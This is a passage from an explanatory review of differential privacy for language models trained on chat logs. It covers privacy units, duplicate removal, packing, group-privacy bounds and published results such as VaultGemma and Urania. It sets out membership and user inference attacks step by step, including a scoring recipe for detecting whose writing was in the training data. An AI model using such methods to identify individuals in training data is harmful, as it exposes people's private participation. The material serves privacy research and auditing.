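Filters against coordinated accounts can leak information in a similar way, because they look for people who behave alike. In a small test with five participants training a shared model, Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a defence that reduces the influence of participants whose updates look too similar. They added a participant with data like the target's and checked whether the model learned from that data. They could then tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5 per cent for an attack that did not exploit the defence.

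They still advise developers to remove duplicates, because leaving them in would expose far more in practice. This is sound advice for limiting ordinary leaks, but following it does not make the stated ε valid.

### Possible remedies

The privacy accounting can include the selection steps. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) calculates how much privacy a whole pipeline loses when its early steps add no noise. The bound depends on how many surviving records a single change can affect. For duplicate removal, this number, q, is twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates, if adjacent datasets differ by replacing one record. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound for a single release with Laplace noise is ε(1 + q). If the largest group has five records, q is 10, and an ε of 0.1 becomes 1.1. The paper's summary of explicit bounds has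 no entry for duplicate removal followed by DP-SGD with random sampling, the combination a chat developer would most likely want.

The bound also requires a limit on group size. Hu and colleagues expect groups to be small in practice, and note that near-duplicates typically make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But a tenth of ten million conversations is a million, and many of those could repeat one popular prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their bound becomes useless when one record resembles all the others, and they regard such datasets as pathological.

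For those cases they suggest propose-test-release. The developer proposes a ceiling, and the software computes how many records would have to change before the data exceeded it. The software adds noise to that number and trains only if the result is above a threshold, which is about 15 records when ε = 1 and δ is one in a million. Hu and colleagues work this out for a different kind of pre-processing and say the approach extends to others. For a user-level guarantee on chat logs, the test would have to count users instead of records, and popular prompts would force the developer to set a high ceiling and add a lot of noise.

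A simpler remedy is to look for duplicates only within each user's own records. Selection then uses one user's records at a time, as attribution does, and user-level adjacency is valid again with C₀ = 1. This finds a document that one person pasted into twenty conversations, but not one that twenty people pasted once each.

Another option is to select examples without reading them. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) study examples that belong to several people, such as emails, and select them using only the links between people and examples. Their adjacency relation compares two datasets that have the same links, where only the text of one person's records may differ. The software therefore makes the same selection from both, so this step causes no privacy loss. The guarantee covers the content of the person's messages, but not their existence or who took part in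 them.

Ganesh and colleagues settled for this because a cap is hard to apply in a stable way when people share records. Suppose Alice shares a conversation with Bob, Bob shares one with Carol, Carol shares one with Dan, and so on down a long chain. With a cap of one conversation per person, the software keeps the first, skips the second because Bob has reached his cap, keeps the third, and so on. If Alice and her conversation are removed, the software keeps the second, skips the third, and reverses every later choice. They think realistic attacks on their method are quite unlikely, but leave the question open.

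A developer who never trains on the logs, and uses them only to pick public texts that resemble what people ask about, may still reveal whose conversations are in them. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of selection can reveal who is in a private set of images. One method attacked in the paper scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image, so a single private image can determine a score. Another averages over all the private images, which hides individuals better when there are many images but not when there are few.

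The attackers knew the public pool and the candidate private images. To attack a finished model, they also had to plant images in the public pool that the software would select only if a certain private image was present. With 100 private satellite images, they identified up to 21.4 per cent of those used, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of those not used. They inferred which private images were used from the planted images the software selected, after checking separately that such images leave a detectable trace in a trained model.

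In one test of the closest-image method, adding noise to the selection cut the share of private images that the attack identified from 98.4 per cent to 5.4 per cent at ε = 100, and to 1.1 per cent at ε = 10, about what guessing would achieve. Wahdany and colleagues leave a thorough study of how much the noise reduces usefulness to future work. A developer who also trains on the logs must add the privacy loss from selection to the loss from training.

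### Removed examples and replaced examples

When the cap came before duplicate removal, Alice's departure removed one example and added another. Accounting programs for DP-SGD are usually written for adjacent datasets that differ by one added or removed example, a change that shifts the gradient sum by at most C. Replacing an example can shift the sum by up to 2C, because the new gradient may point in the opposite direction from the old one.

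According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with DP, a guarantee that covers replacement is about twice as strong as one that covers only addition or removal at the same ε. A developer who calibrates the noise for removal may therefore report about half the true ε if the selection steps can cause a replacement.

The safe way to convert the guarantee is to treat the replacement as a removal followed by an addition. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one removal or addition then becomes a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)·δ) guarantee for a replacement. For ε = 1, ε becomes 2 and δ is multiplied by about 3.7.

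### Bounding one unit and claiming another

A more basic error is to limit what each conversation contributes but claim privacy for each user. This fails even without unusual data or a clever attacker. Suppose a developer allows at most ten examples from each conversation, calibrates the noise to hide ten examples, and claims user-level privacy with ε = 1. Someone with forty conversations can contribute 400 examples, and the simplest conversion gives that person an ε of 40. Since nothing limits the number of conversations, no finite ε covers every user.

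Bounding each device's contribution has a milder version of this problem. A person who uses a phone, a laptop and a tablet can contribute up to three times the bound, so an ε of 1 for each device becomes 3 for the person. If the developer doesn't know how many devices people use, it should state the privacy guarantee per device.

The reverse mismatch, in which the cap applies to the whole user but the developer claims protection only for each workspace, does no harm if each user's examples are selected separately. When a workspace is removed, examples from the user's other workspaces may replace its examples. The user has at most r examples before and after the removal, so at most 2r examples change. But the developer has no reason to make the weaker claim, because the same cap already supports user-level privacy with C₀ = 1.

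### Units between a conversation and a user

A unit such as user × workspace covers everything one person wrote in one workspace, which improves on protecting single conversations. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the example of a banking assistant that might memorise a customer's account number or preferred branch because the customer mentions it in many exchanges. If all those exchanges are in one workspace, the larger unit covers them together.

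A workspace-level guarantee gives weaker protection to facts that appear in several workspaces. If the man with Parkinson's disease keeps all forty conversations that mention it in one workspace, a guarantee of ε = 1 per workspace covers them all. If he divides them among workspaces for health, travel and family, the bound for the three together is ε = 3. His protection depends on how he organised his workspaces, which he probably did without thinking about model training. People can usually create as many workspaces as they like, so a guarantee for each workspace implies no fixed guarantee for the whole person.

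A user × app privacy unit suits cases where the sensitive fact is that someone used a particular product. It can hide everything a person typed into a mental-health app, much as user × advertiser can hide visits to an addiction clinic. It gives weaker protection to the fact that someone has an illness if they also mentioned it in a general assistant and a work tool.

Selection must also stay within the smaller unit. Suppose Alice pastes p notes into one workspace and later pastes each note into a different workspace. The developer keeps only the first copy of each note across all her workspaces, then caps each workspace at one example. Removing the first workspace deletes one example and adds p from the other workspaces, even though all the data is Alice's. The developer can avoid this by removing duplicates only within each workspace, or by applying the cap first and then removing only exact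 duplicates.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* generally recommends protecting whole users or larger groups where possible. A larger group might be a company whose employees all discuss the same unreleased product, because a user-level guarantee protects a secret less well when two hundred people have typed it. But the guide estimates that fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of units, and far fewer developers have data from that many companies than from that many people. For some applications, the guide also accepts units smaller than a user, such as one user's data for one month, particularly if developers also test the system against realistic attacks.

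## What counts as one event in a chat log?

In ad measurement, an event is easy to identify because someone saw an ad or bought something at a certain moment. A chat log has no such obvious unit, since developers can divide the same text into token sequences, turns, prompts, conversations or sessions. Each division gives a different event-level guarantee, so "event-level privacy with ε = 2" could refer to any of these guarantees.

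Suppose a woman spends an evening asking an assistant about leaving her husband. She sends ten messages in one conversation and names him in the first message. Then she starts a second conversation to draft a letter to a solicitor.

| Unit | Two adjacent logs may differ by | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | A fixed number of tokens in a row, such as 1,024 | A stretch of the first conversation, perhaps starting mid-sentence |
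| Turn | One message or one reply | One of her ten messages |
| Prompt | One input to the model, with any answers the model generates from it during training | One message, plus whatever earlier messages the developer includes as context |
| Conversation | One thread | The ten messages and their replies, or the letter, but not both |
| Session | Everything in one period of use | The whole evening |

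If the unit is a turn, the adjacent log lacks only one message. It still contains the other nine messages and the assistant's replies, and several of these probably mention the husband.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that most papers on private synthetic text never discuss the unit of privacy, which suggests that they protect single examples. It calls comparisons between results for different text units "largely meaningless". Smaller units produce more records, so a given ε is easier to reach but gives weaker protection. The guide also discusses Brown and colleagues' proposal to protect each secret, such as an identity number, wherever it occurs. That would match people's expectations better, but software would first have to find every secret and its exact boundaries, which the guide considers unrealistic at present.

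### From conversations to rows

A language model trains on examples with a fixed maximum number of tokens. Conversations vary in length, so the software cuts long ones into pieces and often joins short ones together to fill an example. This joining is called packing, and it saves computation because an example with a single short conversation would otherwise be mostly blank padding.

DP-SGD computes and clips one gradient for each row. In its basic form, it protects what Ponomareva and colleagues call "one row in a batch", whatever the row contains. They point out that sequence length normally affects only the model's performance, but with DP-SGD it also changes what the guarantee means. A row of 32 tokens holds a sentence or two, while a row of 128 holds a paragraph, so the same ε and δ protect very different amounts of text.

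Take a conversation of 3,000 tokens and rows of 1,024 tokens.

1. Three rows hold 3,072 tokens. The conversation fits into three rows only if at most 72 tokens of other text come before it in its first row.
2. If it starts any later in that row, it runs into a fourth. With a random starting point, this happens about 93 per cent of the time.
3. DP-SGD clips each row separately. If all four rows are in the same batch, the conversation can shift the sum of the gradients by up to 4C.
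4. If ε = 2 for one row, the simplest bound for four rows is ε = 8. The factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 3,000.

Short conversations are better protected. Five conversations of 200 tokens can fit in one row, and the guarantee then covers all five together. But about one in five conversations of that length will cross a row boundary and occupy two rows.

Even the bound of 8 holds only when the real training set is compared with one that lacks those four rows, including any pieces of other conversations in them. If the developer instead removed the conversation from the log and repacked the rest, all the later text would move forward by 3,000 tokens. That is not a whole number of rows, so every later row would start at a different token. One conversation could therefore change any number of training examples, as a near-duplicate can, so a conversation-level configuration with this kind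 of packing is invalid.

The developer can avoid the problem by starting each conversation on a new row and padding its last row. To protect the whole conversation, the developer can then add up the gradients of its rows and clip the total once. The protected unit no longer depends on row length, but the padding wastes some computation.

### Models trained on sequences

Google chose the sequence as the privacy unit for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it trained with DP from the start. The training data was 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, not chat logs. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

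They chose this length to save computation. Shorter sequences let them use larger batches, of about 518,000 sequences, and private training needs large batches to work well. The choice did not depend on what a reader or writer would regard as one private item.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using a sequence as their unit. Packing could split one document across several sequences. The training mixture could also repeat a document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence as a separate unit. A one-page document that appeared seven times could therefore have an ε of 14. The δ is also fairly loose. It should be well below one divided by the number of units, but thirteen trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, which puts δ slightly above that value.

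The guarantee supports the claim that VaultGemma reveals little about text that occurs in only one sequence. The paper's introduction goes further, suggesting that private pretraining keeps a model from being overly influenced by "any single document or user's data", but a per-sequence ε of 2 does not establish this for a long document or a prolific writer.

An experiment gives some reassurance beyond the formal guarantee. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, while every Gemma model trained without DP produced some. This test detects copied wording, so it would miss a model that had learned a private fact and stated it in other words.

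The protection considerably reduced the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40 per cent. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also found that VaultGemma made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models when writing encyclopaedia articles.

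The same researchers fine-tuned another model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, using sequences of 512 tokens as the unit. They reasoned that if only one article described a chatbot, DP would prevent the model from learning about it, because the information would be in one data point. But an article longer than 512 tokens spans several units, and a fact repeated across them has weaker protection. Even specialists can easily confuse the unit that the software clips with the one that a reader has in mind.

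A longer sequence protects more text at once. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a JetBrains code-completion model on the company's own code, using training examples of up to 8,192 tokens. They define adjacent datasets as differing by at most one element. Because their software clips the gradient of each training example, that element is one example, and a programmer may have written hundreds of them.

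They report an ε of about 30 and give no value for δ. They tried four values of ε, from 4 to 1,000, and thought 30 gave the best balance between privacy and quality. At ε = 30 the factor e^ε is about ten trillion, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, and they base their claim of strong protection on a simulated attack. The attack scored code snippets by how likely they were to have been in the training data. It ranked a real training snippet above an unseen one about 90 per cent of the time for the ordinary model and 61 per cent for the private one, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

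The private model trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on eight million, so the much shorter training, rather than DP, may explain part of the difference. JetBrains used the model only for research and did not train it on customers' code.

### One turn or the whole conversation?

In *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024) trained translation models on business dialogues, parliamentary speeches and real customer-support chats in German and English. They compared treating each utterance as a training example with treating each whole dialogue as one. They point out that a customer's name may appear in both the customer's and the agent's lines, so hiding one line does not hide the name.

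Using whole chats instead of utterances as the unit cut the support data from 13,380 examples to 355. With ε = 10, the utterance-level model still translated single lines well, but the chat-level models did poorly.

They then tested an attack that classifies a line as training data if the model predicts it well enough. For the support chats at ε = 10, the lines that the attack correctly identified contained about 40 per cent of the personal details in the sample when the unit was an utterance, and none when it was a chat. This probably exaggerates the benefit of the larger unit, because the private chat-level models had learned little from their few examples and so had little to leak. The attack also used a threshold based on an utterance-level model, so it may have been less suited to the other models.

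The formal argument for the larger unit is stronger. Extending a guarantee from one item to k items multiplies ε by k and, in the simplest bound, multiplies δ by k·e^((k−1)ε). With ε = 1 and k = 99, the number of utterances in the longest support chat, δ grows by a factor of more than 10⁴⁴. Any realistic starting value of δ then ends up above 1, so the inequality no longer limits anything.

### Publishing statistics about conversations

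Google's Urania system, described by Liu, Cohen and colleagues in *URANIA* (2025), counts each conversation as one event. It publishes summaries of what people use a chatbot for, rather than training a model on the conversations.

1. The system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its subject.
2. A DP algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
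3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts.
5. A language model writes a summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

The limit of five keywords is a contribution bound that applies to each conversation. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the centres, the group sizes and the keyword counts. It covers only the published summaries, since the system still reads every conversation.

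Liu and colleagues designed Urania to improve on Clio, Anthropic's system for the same task. Clio tells a language model to leave out personal details and publishes only large groups. This may work well, but it depends on how reliably the model follows instructions, and a later version might behave differently. Urania's summaries cannot reveal more about one conversation than ε and δ allow, even if the model ignores its instructions.

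*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applies Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The conversations contain more than 5.2 million prompts, but the privacy unit is a single conversation. All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0, so adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.04.

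Counts and short summaries need far less information from each conversation than a trained model does. Randomly sampling the conversations also lowers ε. For example, an analysis with ε = 1 on a random 2 per cent of a pool has an ε of about 0.03 for the whole pool, because most conversations are never used.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they aim to protect individual users, which goes beyond the formal unit of privacy. The difference matters less at such a small ε. Because δ is zero, a user with 25 conversations in the pool still has a guarantee of ε = 1, and a user with 100 has ε = 4.

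### A prompt and all its answers

Reinforcement learning creates a different kind of event. In one common form, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt against a reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, protect a prompt, its reference answer and every response the model generates from it as one event.

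Zhao and colleagues had to change what DP-SGD clips. If the model writes eight responses to each prompt and the software clips each response's gradient separately to a norm of at most C, removing one prompt removes eight gradients and can shift the gradient sum by up to 8C. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the eight gradients and clip the result once, so one prompt shifts the sum by at most C however many responses it has.

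This works only if each response's score depends solely on other responses to the same prompt. Some training methods also adjust scores across the whole batch, so one prompt could change the gradients of all the others, and the limit of C would no longer hold.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical private run that ignored the scores, in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ε = 8. The scores raised accuracy by 2.65 percentage points on one set of maths problems and 3.24 on another. The private model kept 85 to 90 per cent of the improvement from training without DP, but only 45 per cent on a set of common-sense questions.

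These results show that a model can learn from rewards with DP, but ε = 8 only weakly limits attacks. The guarantee would still allow an attacker who wrongly flagged one in 10,000 prompts absent from the training data to correctly flag about 30 per cent of those present.

Zhao and colleagues write, "The unit is a prompt, not a person." Their prompts were separate benchmark problems, whereas prompts from a chat log often overlap. Suppose a developer turns each of the woman's ten messages into a prompt and includes all the earlier messages as context. Her first message, which names her husband, is part of all ten prompts. If each prompt has an ε of 8, the simplest bound on ε for that message is 80. The developer could avoid this by using one prompt from each conversation, or by clipping all of a conversation's prompts together.

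### Why choose an event-level unit?

Event-level training does not require a record of who wrote what. A user-level method has to group examples by author, so each conversation must keep some identifier until grouping is done. A developer that de-links chats from user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, can still protect each conversation with DP. To protect whole users, it would have to keep some link between each user's chats, and anyone who broke into the training system could use that link to reassemble a person's history. With event-level training, the developer also doesn't have to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

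Noise harms training less when the unit is a conversation rather than a user. Suppose 250,000 people have each contributed 40 conversations, ten million in total, and each training step samples 1 per cent of the units. A batch then contains about 100,000 conversations if the unit is a conversation, but only 2,500 users if the unit is a user. With the same noise multiplier and number of steps, both versions have the same ε for their own unit. But DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size, so the noise in the average gradient is 40 times larger when the unit is a user. For a small developer, this difference could determine whether private training produces a useful model.

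Standard software supports event-level units. Grigorenko and colleagues used Opacus, a library that clips the gradient of each example, and Google trained VaultGemma with similar components from its JAX Privacy library. User-level privacy takes more work. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a popular user-level algorithm that gives developers two more settings to tune, the number of training steps on each user's data and the size of those steps.

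Where many people have typed the same secret, *How to DP-fy Your Data* does not consider user-level DP fundamentally stronger than example-level DP.

If the unit is a conversation and a person has had only one, the two guarantees are identical for that person, because removing the conversation and removing the person produce the same dataset. The event-level unit may even protect that person better, because its noise does less damage and the developer can therefore choose a smaller ε. Frequent users get the same protection for anything they mention in only one conversation, such as a password they paste once.

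## What does a per-example guarantee leave exposed when one person appears many times?

An example-level guarantee weakens with each additional example a person contributes. The group privacy result, which follows in a few lines from the definition of differential privacy, gives an upper bound on how much the guarantee weakens.

### From one example to k examples

Suppose a user contributed k examples. Let D₀ be the full dataset. Removing her examples one at a time gives D₁, D₂ and so on, up to Dₖ, which has none of them. Each dataset is adjacent to the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model in some set S.

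1. The guarantee for one removal gives p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ.
2. It also gives p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ. Substituting this into the first line gives p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + δ(1 + e^ε).
3. After k removals, p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).
4. The sum in the last bracket is a geometric series, equal to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Adding the examples back one at a time gives the same inequality in the other direction. So an (ε, δ) guarantee for one example implies a (kε, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)) guarantee for k examples. The factor k·e^((k−1)ε), used above for the customer-support chats, is a cruder bound on the multiplier of δ, because it replaces every term of the series with the largest one.

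With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one example, the formula gives these values:

| Examples from one user | ε | Factor e^ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.0000037 |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 0.000086 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.70 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.3 million | 1.9 |

Once δ reaches 1, the inequality no longer limits anything, so the formula gives this user no guarantee from the fifteenth conversation onward. The man who mentioned his Parkinson's disease in forty conversations is far past that point.

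Cutting the per-example δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² helps only a little, moving the last useful row from 14 examples to 28. A smaller ε helps much more. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each conversation, forty conversations together have ε = 4 and a δ of about 0.0005, which is weak but still a guarantee.

All these figures are upper bounds on the privacy loss, and they must hold for every algorithm that satisfies the definition, including some that no one would use. Tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. A δ above 1 means that the bound no longer guarantees anything, but it doesn't show that data has leaked. What an attacker could actually learn depends on the particular algorithm.

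### What an attacker can see through Gaussian noise

An algorithm might publish a single number after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The published number is centred on 0.5 if a certain example is in the data and on 0 if it isn't. An attacker who knows both centres must decide from the published number whether the example was in the data.

The attacker's best strategy is to guess that the example is present whenever the number exceeds a threshold. If the attacker accepts being wrong about 1 per cent of absent examples, the threshold is 2.33. When the example is present, the number exceeds 2.33 only 3.4 per cent of the time, so the attacker nearly always misses it.

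Suppose a user contributed ten such examples, and each shifts the number by 0.5 in the same direction. The centre moves to 5, and the same threshold detects the user 99.6 per cent of the time. This is the exact success rate of the best possible attack, unlike the figure from the group privacy formula. A shift of half a standard deviation corresponds to ε of about 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, close to the values that developers report for trained models, so the noise for one example was not unusually weak.

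Researchers now often measure real attacks on this scale. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, summarise an attack by a number μ, the shift in standard deviations that would produce the same success rate:

μ = Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of those absent, μ is 0.5 when it detects 3.4 per cent of those present and 5 when it detects 99.6 per cent.

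### Why one person's gradients point the same way

DP-SGD adds noise to a long list of numbers instead of one, so a user's gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel. The noise is equally strong in every direction, which means that only the length of the user's summed gradient matters. If each of k gradients has length L and the cosine of the angle between any two is c, the sum has length

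L · √(k + k(k − 1)c)

The cosine is 0 for unrelated gradients and 1 for identical directions. If one gradient shifts the result by half a standard deviation, the best attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent detects the user this often:

| Examples | Unrelated (c = 0) | Slightly similar (c = 0.1) | Same direction (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
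| 5 | 11% | 16% | 57% |
| 10 | 23% | 44% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even a slight similarity matters, because the shared part of the gradients grows in proportion to k, while the unrelated parts grow only with the square root of k. The table describes a single noisy sum. In real training, random sampling leaves most of a user's examples out of any one step, but the shared direction can build up over thousands of steps.

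Examples from one person usually have something in common. An example's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, each of which shows how to change the model to make that token more likely after the words before it. If forty emails end with the same name, job title and phone number, those tokens add nearly the same component to all forty gradients. A fact repeated in different words probably has a similar but weaker effect, since the model has to learn the same association each time. Favourite phrases, habitual misspellings and a preference for long sentences probably have this weaker effect too.

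Per-example clipping does not prevent one user from having a large total influence on training, since forty gradients, each clipped to length C, can still add up to 40C. A check for unusually long gradients would not find the user either, because each of the forty may have an ordinary length.

### An attack on whole users

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) provided the first evidence that this happens in large language models. Earlier attacks on these models usually tested whether a specific text was in the training data, so the attacker already needed to have that text. A user inference attack tests whether any of a person's writing was in the data, and the attacker needs only some other writing by that person, such as a few emails received from a colleague.

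The attacker also needs to know how probable the fine-tuned model considers a given text. The attack has three steps.

1. For each of the person's m available texts x, the attacker computes log(p(x)/p_ref(x)), where p is the probability under the fine-tuned model and p_ref is the probability under a reference model that never trained on the person's data.
2. The attacker averages these m values.
3. If the average is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person's writing was in the fine-tuning data.

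The reference model corrects for some texts being easy to predict even without fine-tuning. An email full of stock phrases gets a high probability from any model, so the attacker measures how much fine-tuning raised that probability. Kandpal and colleagues normally used the same model before fine-tuning as the reference. An attacker without that model could use an unrelated one of similar size, but the attack would be somewhat less accurate.

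They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on three datasets, each time training on half of the users and keeping the other half for comparison. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker and never trained on these. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen participant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-participant, which is 50 per cent for an attacker who guesses.

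| Dataset | Users | Median texts per user | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 279 | 88% | 4.4% |
| CC News articles | 2,839 websites | 87 | 66% | 4.3% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 144 | 56% | 1.5% |

In CC News, a "user" is a website, so only two of the datasets concern individual people. The Reddit result is barely better than guessing.

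The researchers explain the differences with a bound. In an idealised setting, the average score is at most α · χ², where α is the user's share of the training data and χ² measures how much the user's writing differs from everyone else's. Both are high for the Enron emails, which come from few people, each with a large share, and are full of names, addresses and signatures. Reddit users each have a tiny share, and one user's comments have little in common beyond a topic or a manner of writing.

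A single email per person was enough for the attack to reach an AUROC of 73 per cent on Enron. The models had learned how each participant writes in general, as well as the particular texts. As training continued, the models got better at predicting unseen texts by participants and worse at predicting texts by everyone else, and the attack improved almost exactly in step with the gap between the two.

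Whether such an attack matters depends on what taking part reveals. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on messages from people with a rare disease, learning that someone took part reveals that they have the disease. Taking part is usually not sensitive for a general assistant with a billion users, although the same accumulation also weakens protection for facts that people repeat. An attacker who sees only an assistant's replies cannot compute the score directly, so the attack works best on models with public weights or services that reveal probabilities.

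### The same attack on a model trained with DP

Kandpal and colleagues then retrained on the Enron emails with example-level DP, treating each email as one example. The percentages below represent few people, because only 68 of the 136 senders were in the training data.

| Training | AUROC | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 88.1% | 27.9% (19 people) | 4.4% (3 people) |
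| ε = 32 | 67.9% | 10.3% (7 people) | 10.3% (7 people) |
| ε = 8 | 66.7% | 10.3% (7 people) | 8.8% (6 people) |
| ε = 2 | 64.7% | 11.8% (8 people) | 8.8% (6 people) |

DP helped a good deal by most measures. The AUROC fell by more than 20 points, and at a 5 per cent false positive rate the attack found fewer than half as many people. It still did better than guessing, even at ε = 2. At that ε and the experiment's δ of 10⁻⁶, the formal guarantee gives no protection to anyone with eight or more emails, because the group privacy formula gives a δ above 1.

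The last column goes the other way, with detection at 1 per cent false positives roughly doubling, but the increase amounts to three or four people. With 68 non-participants, a 1 per cent rate does not allow even one false accusation, so the result depends heavily on the single highest-scoring non-participant. A reliable increase would be alarming, because an attacker who rarely accuses the wrong person is the most dangerous kind. On these figures, it is safer to conclude that example-level DP did not clearly reduce this kind of detection than that it increased it.

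Lowering ε from 32 to 2 reduced the AUROC by only about three points, roughly the reported sampling error for Enron. For one email, the same change reduces the factor e^ε from about 80 trillion to about 7. The per-example ε was therefore a poor indicator of how exposed these frequent senders were.

Some of the protection may also have come from the private models learning less. They predicted new emails worse than the ordinary model did after a third of one pass through the data, and a model that has learned less from its data has less to reveal about the people in it. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of the noise.

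### Signatures, duplicates and limits

Kandpal and colleagues planted artificial users in the news and Reddit data to study people who are easier to identify than average. Each was a copy of a real user with one short phrase inserted into every text, like an email signature. A five-token phrase raised the AUROC on news from 63 to 69 per cent, and a ten-token phrase raised it on Reddit from 56 to 65 per cent.

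The researchers also used these planted users to test clipping without noise. They set the clipping length to the smallest gradient length seen in ordinary training, so nearly every gradient was shortened, but the attack worked as well as before. The planted users' gradients were about as long as everyone else's, so clipping shortened them all about equally and did not change the direction that the planted users' gradients shared.

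Limiting each user's data worked much better. With 100 news articles per planted user, the AUROC was 77 per cent, and with five it was close to chance. These models were trained without DP, so the limit alone caused the drop, but the experiment tested only one attack, and a better one might still succeed. Removing exact duplicates within each website's articles also helped, reducing the AUROC for ordinary news sites from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent. The attack does not depend on such duplicates, though, because it also succeeded on the Reddit and Enron data, which had none.

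### Do larger and newer models behave the same way?

The 2023 experiments used small models, and only one experiment compared sizes. On the news data, models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters were equally exposed, with an AUROC of about 65 per cent for both. The larger model predicted articles by participants and non-participants better, so the gap between the two groups stayed about the same.

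Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Enron test with example-level DP on a larger model or with more people. Most later research still tests single passages. *EL-MIA* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for sensitive names and other details, notes that attacks on text have mostly targeted sequences of a fixed length, though some target entire books or datasets.

It is hard to tell whether a large model was trained on a particular passage. The best result in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of 18 attacks across several stages of training, was an AUROC of 68 per cent. But *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) found that attacks on large language models succeed when they combine scores from individual paragraphs to test many documents together. This fits the idea that someone with a hundred conversations in the data is easier to detect than any one of those conversations, although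 a collection of documents need not come from one author.

The largest recent test of repetition is the audit by Mitchell and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Enron emails and planted 3,000 artificial emails in the training data, repeated between 1 and 30 times. They checked whether the model assigned these a higher probability than 3,000 similar emails left out of training. With ten copies of each planted email, this comparison perfectly separated the most detectable kind from the emails left out. Planted emails were still detectable, though less easily, when the attacker saw only synthetic emails the model generated.

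This confirms on a much larger model that repetition exposes text. But identical copies are the extreme case, because their gradients all point the same way, and the attacker already had the exact wording. The audit also does not test whether DP protects repeated text, because the runs with DP used a smaller model, only one copy of each email and very little noise. The formal bound for those runs was a μ of about 13,000, on a scale where 5 already means near-certain detection. The researchers recommend planting repeated texts to test group privacy, and a developer could do this with a realistic amount of noise.

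The closest thing to such a test concerns VaultGemma, which has a per-sequence guarantee. Google tested whether the model would continue randomly drawn passages word for word and found no memorised text, but few passages in a huge collection occur often. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test with passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text.

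VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of these passages, compared with 10.9 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model twice its size and 10.7 per cent for a Llama model of about the same size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8 per cent.

One weakness of the result is that the repetitions were counted in the Pile, not in VaultGemma's own training data. Some frequent passages may also be predictable without memorisation. That cannot explain one published example, in which VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash from its first half. A hash is a random-looking string computed from a file, so a model could hardly guess it.

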